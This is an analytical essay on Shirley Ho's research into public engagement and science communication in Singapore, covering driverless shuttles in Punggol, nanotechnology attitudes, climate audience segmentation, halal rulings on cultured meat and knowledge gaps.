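The authors recommend training, aimed especially at scientists who are unenthusiastic about engagement or feel little obligation to do it. Confidence was more closely linked to willingness among these scientists than among others, but the difference was small. All the interactions between confidence and the other factors together added only 1.5% to the explained variance. Unenthusiastic scientists may also be the least likely to sign up for a course, and a one-time survey cannot show whether training would make anyone more willing.

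Ho and colleagues also recommend mentoring by scientists with a strong sense of duty, and more opportunities to serve local communities or inform policy. These incentives appeal to conscience and cost little. But the researchers measured confidence only in terms of skills, so they say they cannot advise institutes on providing time, funding or organisational help. The 2020 study suggests institutes should provide these too, and count engagement when they evaluate staff. Otherwise the most dutiful scientists will do the extra work at the expense of their careers.

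Consultation also requires listening, which the survey hardly measured. Ho and colleagues describe public engagement as two-way communication, yet their examples include giving media interviews and supplying a press office with scientific information. Their examples of confidence are explaining facts clearly and adapting to different audiences. A scientist could do all of this well and still be bad at listening to objections. Scientists also rarely have the power to act on objections, so a regulator or minister who can change the plan needs to take part.

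Generative AI could help scientists explain their work. Ho contributed to a 2024 piece in *Nature Human Behaviour* on generative AI in science communication, and language models have improved a great deal since then. A scientist who struggles with plain language can now ask a chatbot for a first draft and spend the time saved on checking it. But if scientists use that time to produce more leaflets instead of meeting more people, the public will get more information without gaining any influence.

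### Promotion or consultation?

Ho's 2021 call for consultation is in tension with her remark that driverless cars may not become widely used in Singapore without efforts to promote them. She said that low uptake would limit the benefits to society. NTU Singapore's *Safety concerns determine level of public support for driverless vehicles* (2021), the university's short version of the announcement, includes the remark about promotion but not the call for consultation.

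An organisation can both promote a technology and consult the public about it, but the two have different aims. Promotion aims to win acceptance, while consultation has to let people reject the technology, or it is just more promotion. Ho asks for concerns to be "taken into consideration", which could mean adjusting the cars without asking whether people want them.

There is a case for not giving the public a veto, because a majority who don't need driverless transport could block a service that would help people who cannot drive. A government might therefore reasonably go ahead despite objections, but it should then be honest about which decisions are open to public influence. A useful test is whether the organisers can name in advance a result that would make them delay, redesign or abandon the project.

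Other researchers have held discussions closer to what Ho seems to want. Chng, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility*, report on dialogues with 945 people in 15 cities. Chng, Anowar and Cheah (2021), in *To embrace or not to embrace?*, combined a survey with a citizen debate in Singapore and found that the public wanted clearer rules on liability and assurance that testing was rigorous. A legislature and a regulator can meet these demands in a way that a publicity campaign cannot.

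### The 2026 rides in Punggol

Kok (2025), in *Tough questions lie ahead as Singapore accelerates push for driverless vehicles*, reported that the transport ministry had promised that autonomous shuttles in Punggol, a residential town in north-eastern Singapore, would carry no passengers until residents and road users were more comfortable with them. This made public comfort a condition for the next step, at least in principle, although the ministry would presumably decide when people were comfortable enough.

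The transport company Grab began offering the public free autonomous shuttle rides in early 2026. *Punggol's second autonomous shuttle draws hundreds of bookings on launch day* (Anand, 2026) reports that a second operator, ComfortDelGro, followed in June and received hundreds of bookings on its first day. Samuel Chng, who also worked on the citizen dialogues, argues in the SUTD commentary that a smooth journey often builds more confidence than pages of technical documents. But he warns that curiosity is not the same as trust, and that the real test is whether people keep using the shuttles after the novelty and free fares end. Grab has since planned such a test. CNA's *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol* (2026) reports that an on-demand service would open gradually to the public in the last quarter of the year, at commercial fares.

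Paying customers would show that some people want the service, but not what everyone else thinks of it, and many of the people affected never book a ride. On 5 November a shuttle turned left over a pedestrian crossing in Punggol as a schoolgirl began to walk across on a green light. AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way to woman* (2026) notes that in July the Land Transport Authority had described feedback on the shuttles as "overwhelmingly positive". Four days after the incident, CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) reported that parents of young children were particularly worried, but residents were open to the trials continuing.

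Given Ho's experiment, the worry is unsurprising. The residents' continued openness may mean that months of uneventful rides influence people more than a favourable blog post does, though a news report cannot establish that. Ho's advice to provide continuous information also applies well to the incident. A video of the crossing was already circulating on social media when Grab said it was reviewing the case with its partner WeRide and the authority, so neither Grab nor the authority could be the first to inform the public. They can still publish the review's findings and any resulting changes.

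Drivers also have a stake in the trials. In August the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore was looking to expand the use of AVs because it was short of transport workers, according to AsiaOne's *NDR 2026* (2026). In October the MP Yeo Wan Ling told Parliament that taxi and private-hire drivers were increasingly anxious about their livelihoods, as AsiaOne's *'Will there still be enough trips for our drivers?'* (2026) reports. Chng writes that he and his colleagues have been studying the transition with transport workers, operators and government agencies, so drivers have some way to be heard. Kok gives an example of what can happen otherwise. In 2024, taxi drivers in the Chinese city of Wuhan petitioned the authorities to limit a fast-growing fleet of robotaxis.

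The rides mainly give residents experience of the shuttles, along with some information about how they behave. They give residents little say in whether the service expands, and a passenger feedback form is a poor substitute. Residents could usefully have a say in some decisions, such as when a shuttle should wait for pedestrians. The video shows that the crossing was clear when the shuttle began its turn, and that the girl had waited about five seconds after the light turned green. Some social media users argued that a human driver might also have assumed she was not going to cross. Engineers could program a shuttle to wait whenever a child is standing at a green light, but this would slow journeys and make some drivers behind it impatient. Punggol's parents, passengers and drivers are at least as well placed as the engineers to decide whether that is worth it.

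## How should communication differ between audiences?

Ho and her co-authors advise communicators to find out about an audience before addressing it. They have studied how audiences differ in what they want to know and in how they respond to the same information. For example, a parent in Punggol, a passenger who uses a wheelchair and a taxi driver would each want to know something different about the same driverless shuttle, and they might form different opinions of it even if they all read the same notice.

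### How values filter information

Two value predispositions that Ho often studies are religiosity and deference to scientists. Religiosity could act as a filter on how people judge a technology's benefits. Suppose two people read and believe that nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across, could help doctors detect cancer earlier. One takes this as a good reason to fund the research, while the other, who is more religious, feels that scientists are tampering with nature and so gives the benefit less weight.

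In survey data, such a filter appears as an interaction, meaning the link between two variables is stronger for some people than for others. An interaction differs from a gap in average support. If religious people were less supportive than others but new information changed their support just as much, the survey results would not justify informing them differently.

In an experiment at Yale Law School, people with pro-commerce values who received balanced information about nanotechnology tended to conclude that its benefits outweighed its risks, while people with egalitarian values tended to conclude the opposite, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008). A ministry's leaflet could therefore divide its readers even if it were balanced.

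Experts, like the public, use mental shortcuts to judge risk. In *Value Predispositions, Mass Media, and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology*, Ho, Scheufele and Corley (2011) found that experts relied on trust in scientists when they judged the risks of nanotechnology, while the public relied on religious beliefs. A scientist writing a leaflet should not assume that her own reading of the evidence is neutral.

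### Nanotechnology in the United States and Singapore

In *Value predispositions as perceptual filters*, Liang, Ho and colleagues (2013) asked whether these filters work the same way in different cultures. They compared an online survey of 585 Americans from July 2010 with a telephone survey of 719 people in Singapore from February 2011. They measured religiosity by asking how much guidance religion provides in everyday life, and deference by agreement with statements such as "Scientists know best what is good for the public".

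On ten-point scales, the two samples were almost equally religious (5.8 in the United States and 5.7 in Singapore). Singaporeans deferred more to scientists (5.5 versus 4.4) and more strongly supported government funding for nanotechnology (6.3 versus 4.5), and the filters also differed between the two samples.

| Link with support for funding | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit | Weaker among more religious people (β = −.06) | Much the same at all levels of religiosity |
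| Perceived risk | Much the same at all levels of religiosity | Stronger among more religious people (β = −.11) |
| Familiarity with nanotechnology | Positive at all levels of deference | Positive mainly among people with low deference (β = −.10) |

Each β in the table shows how much the link changes when religiosity or deference rises by one standard deviation, so the effects are modest. Liang and colleagues attribute the last effect to the United States in their abstract, but to Singapore in their results and discussion. They also tested whether values changed the link between *knowledge* and support differently in the two countries, and found no difference.

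Ho and her colleagues suggest that devout Americans, most of them Christians, object to nanotechnology on moral grounds, while Buddhism, Taoism, Islam and Hinduism teach people to protect the natural world, which makes environmental risks matter more to their followers. But these followers made up only about half of the Singapore sample, and the religiosity question measured how strongly religion guides people, not what it teaches them. Comparing devout Buddhists with devout Christians within Singapore would test this explanation better.

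Liang and colleagues advise officials to reassure the public, especially religious groups, that regulators will keep the risks of nanotechnology low. They warn that religious beliefs may otherwise hold back the technology in the United States. Their results suggest that this advice suits Singapore better. In the American sample, religiosity changed how much weight people gave the benefits but not the risks, so reassurance about risk would not address the difference between more and less religious Americans.

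### Dividing an audience into segments

Audience segmentation sorts people into groups that a campaign can address separately, using many traits at once rather than a single one such as religiosity. In *Audience Segmentation for Campaign Design* (Detenber, Rosenthal et al., 2016), Ho and three co-authors used this method to study how Singaporeans think about climate change.

Their telephone survey of 1,006 people in March 2014 had 88 items on topics such as worry about global warming, news use and what citizens and the government should do. They first tried a 15-item tool that US researchers had used to sort Americans into six groups. It put 95% of Singaporeans into three of these groups (the alarmed, the concerned and the cautious), and almost nobody counted as doubtful or dismissive.

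They then ran a latent class analysis. This method assumes that a population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers, and estimates which group each respondent probably belongs to. They tried three, four, five and six groups, and removed measures that did little to tell the groups apart. They settled on three groups and 23 measures through a process they call "partly data driven and partly intuitive". For example, they kept a question about scientific consensus because they considered the belief important, although the groups explained only about 4% of the variation in the answers.

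| Segment | Share | Typical member | Proposed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 50% | Younger, better educated, most worried, thinks citizens should do more | Climate change can harm you personally, and here are easy ways to act, such as sorting recycling |
| Disengaged | 35% | Below-average education and income, pays little attention to the issue, least worried | The risk affects things you care about, you can make a difference, and there are vouchers or discounts for doing so |
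| Passive | 15% | Oldest, follows the news most closely, looks to the government | Individuals must act as well as the government, and other people already do |

The groups also differed in their plans for the next year. The concerned were the most likely to say they would look more often for information about products' environmental impact, and the disengaged were the least likely.

This check is weaker than it looks. One of the measures used to form the groups was how often people had looked for such information, talked about it with family and friends, discussed irresponsible companies or spread the word about them. The check measured whether people said they would do these four things more often. The "passive" group had done them the most, so a member who planned to continue at the same level would have seemed unmotivated, though she might already have been doing more than anyone else.

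Detenber and colleagues did not test any of the messages. They acknowledge that they did not measure environmental values, so they could not say what the disengaged care about. Their advice is least specific for this group, although the group makes up more than a third of the population and is the hardest to reach.

Ho does not appear to have published an equivalent study for AI, and the climate segments would be a poor substitute because someone who worries about rising seas may be relaxed about driverless buses. Segments also go out of date. Detenber and Rosenthal point out in *Climate change audience segmentation* that public opinion on climate change fluctuates, and they suggest using segmentation to track the changes.

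### Muslim consumers and cultured meat

Sometimes one audience needs a fact that others don't. Singapore was the first country to approve the sale of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. About 15% of its residents are Muslim, and for them it matters whether the meat is halal (permissible under Islamic law). For *Halal or not?*, Ho, Ou and Vijayan (2023) held three online focus groups with 24 Muslims in 2022, one group per generation.

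The participants agreed that cultured meat would have to be halal before they ate it. They asked whether producers would take cells from properly slaughtered animals and whether the meat might contain pork. They trusted MUIS, the government body that oversees Muslim affairs in Singapore, to decide, but they wanted food regulators to first establish that the meat was safe.

On other matters, their concerns resembled those earlier research had found among non-Muslims, such as long-term effects on health. Some confused cultured meat with plant-based meat, and a few said they had eaten cultured meat years before it was on sale. Ho and her co-authors recommend explaining the difference, describing risks and benefits accurately, and having government institutions provide the information because Muslims trust them. The researchers acknowledge that their study is too small to show how common these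 views are among Muslims in Singapore.

In 2022, nobody could have given the participants an official answer to their main question, because MUIS had not yet taken a position. MUIS issued a ruling in February 2024 and has since explained it to consumers in a booklet, *From Lab to Table Novel Food from an Islamic Perspective*. The booklet says that cultured meat may be halal if its raw materials and preparation meet certain conditions, which it sets out. The ruling did not certify any particular product as halal. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Muis says more rigorous parameters still need to be fulfilled* (2024) reported that certification guidelines would also have to cover matters such as testing, labelling and keeping halal and non-halal materials apart. A company that advertised its cultured chicken as halal based on the ruling alone would therefore have misled Muslim consumers.

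The ruling may have made some Muslims more willing to try cultured meat, but none of Ho's studies tests this. In *Examining Muslims' Opinions Toward Cultured Meat in Singapore*, Ho, Wijaya and Ou (2024) surveyed 658 Muslims and related their views to how much they care about whether food is halal. This cannot show how a ruling would change those views. Other countries may lack an authority that most Muslims accept. *Cultured Meat and Its Acceptability in Muslim Societies*, a review, notes that trust in religious authorities and certifiers varies between countries and diaspora communities.

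### Passengers with different needs

In February and March 2022, Ho and her graduate student Wenqi Tan held nine focus groups on autonomous public transport with 60 people. Some were parents of young children, some were older adults, and others had disabilities that affect walking. Ho reports that the participants wanted easy-to-use communication channels that addressed their concerns, proof that the technology was safe and reliable, and communication that included a diverse range of commuters.

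Singapore's plans for autonomous transport often mention older and disabled people together as likely beneficiaries. Tan and Ho compared 21 older adults with 20 people with disabilities and found that they faced different barriers and wanted different kinds of communication. In *New pub on autonomous vehicles in Travel Behav & Soc (with Tan)*, Ho warns against treating their experiences as the same. But members of both groups felt that the designers had in mind a young, non-disabled passenger who was keen on technology.

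Better communication cannot fix that by itself, and advertising the service with pictures of wheelchair users would make matters worse if their wheelchairs did not fit through the door. Tan and Ho conclude from the participants' answers that the system has put efficiency ahead of including different kinds of people, which is a criticism of the service rather than its publicity.

Practical information is more useful, provided it stays up to date. According to the Ministry of Transport's *Inclusive Features for AV Shuttle Services* (2025), a safety operator on board can assist passengers during the initial pilot, and staff on the ground help people get on and off. Passengers who rely on this help need to know well in advance when the shuttles will stop carrying an operator and who will help them afterwards.

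People also differ in what they think could go wrong. Ho and Goh compared the views of drivers, non-drivers and developers on the technology and its environmental, economic, personal and societal implications. Because the three groups differed mainly over risks, one account of the benefits might suit everyone, but an account of the risks needs more care. For example, a developer might write about sensors failing in heavy rain when a taxi driver wants to read about jobs. Ho and Goh did not test whether either account would help.

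### Who learns from which media

Some people know less about a technology because information does not reach them in a form they can use. According to the knowledge gap hypothesis, better-educated people learn faster from the media, so more coverage can leave everyone better informed and still widen the gap between social groups. Dietram Scheufele, one of Ho's co-authors on nanotechnology, warns in UW–Madison's *U.S. faces widening information gap on nanotechnology* that such gaps could create "two classes of citizens", only one able to make informed choices. That risk is a reason to close the gaps even if knowledge only weakly predicts support for a technology.

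Ho, Looi and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the knowledge gap hypothesis in the United States and Singapore*, suspected that people's field of study mattered more than their level of education. In the United States, the gap in nanotechnology knowledge between people from science and non-science disciplines was wider among those who paid more attention to the media or discussed nanotechnology more. Level of education had no such consistent effect. They did not find a widening gap in Singapore.

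A lawyer may need as much help with a nanotechnology article as someone who left school at 16. Communicators should therefore write for people without scientific training, and should not assume that more articles will help them catch up. In both countries, attention to traditional news, online media and documentaries was related to knowledge, so a ministry has several channels to choose from.

Other studies make it hard to recommend one medium over another. *Another (methodological) look at knowledge gaps and the Internet's potential* (2014) found that the knowledge gap could narrow or grow more slowly when less-educated Americans used television and the internet more for science. In *Decreasing the knowledge gap among different socioeconomic status groups*, Yang and Ho tested newspapers and television as ways to narrow the gap in knowledge of climate change in Singapore. In *The Perceived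 Familiarity Gap Hypothesis* (2015), Lee and Ho asked Singaporeans how familiar they felt with nanotechnology. Thinking hard about the news generally closed the gap in perceived familiarity, but newspapers widened it among people who thought hard about the news.

How people use information may matter more than where they find it. *Extending the knowledge gap hypothesis* reports an online survey in which education and income did not predict knowledge of nanotechnology, but people's habits of seeking and processing information did. A ministry could air a documentary on every channel and still not reach people who have no reason to watch it. It might do better to provide the information where people already need it, such as at a shuttle stop.

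### Does fitting the message to the group work?

The MUIS booklet informs people because it answers a question they were already asking. A message fitted to people's values, however, may simply use the argument most likely to persuade them. Detenber and colleagues advise campaigners to keep presenting climate change as a source of personal harm to sustain the concerned group's worry. The harm is real, but those people already know about it, so the message mainly keeps them worried.

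A rough test for tailored messages is whether the sender would be happy for every group to read every version. A drone company would fail this test if it promised strict regulation to religious groups and light regulation to investors. A ministry could give Muslims extra information about slaughter and wheelchair users extra information about ramps and still pass.

People within the same group also differ. Some of the 24 Muslims in the focus groups would not try cultured meat even if it were halal. One feared that growing meat in a laboratory would lead to designer babies, a concern that a halal certificate would not address. In the climate study, intentions within the passive group varied so much that it overlapped with the concerned group, and the authors think it may be more than one group. A campaign that relied on these labels would send many people messages that don't suit them.

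None of these studies by Ho and her co-authors gave different groups different messages and compared the results. The Yale experiment comes closer because it tested the effect of giving people information, but that information was balanced, not tailored to people with particular values. Detenber and Rosenthal write that there is evidence that segmentation can support effective social marketing, which uses marketing methods to change behaviour for the public good, but a campaign can change behaviour without leaving people better informed.

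To test tailoring properly, researchers would measure people's values first, then randomly give each person a message written for their own group, for another group or for everyone. They would need to measure understanding as well as support, since a tailored message could raise one without the other. The message for everyone should clearly answer the questions each group is known to ask. If it did as well as the tailored versions, a ministry could publish a single leaflet with a section on halal status or wheelchair access, and readers could decide which parts concerned them.
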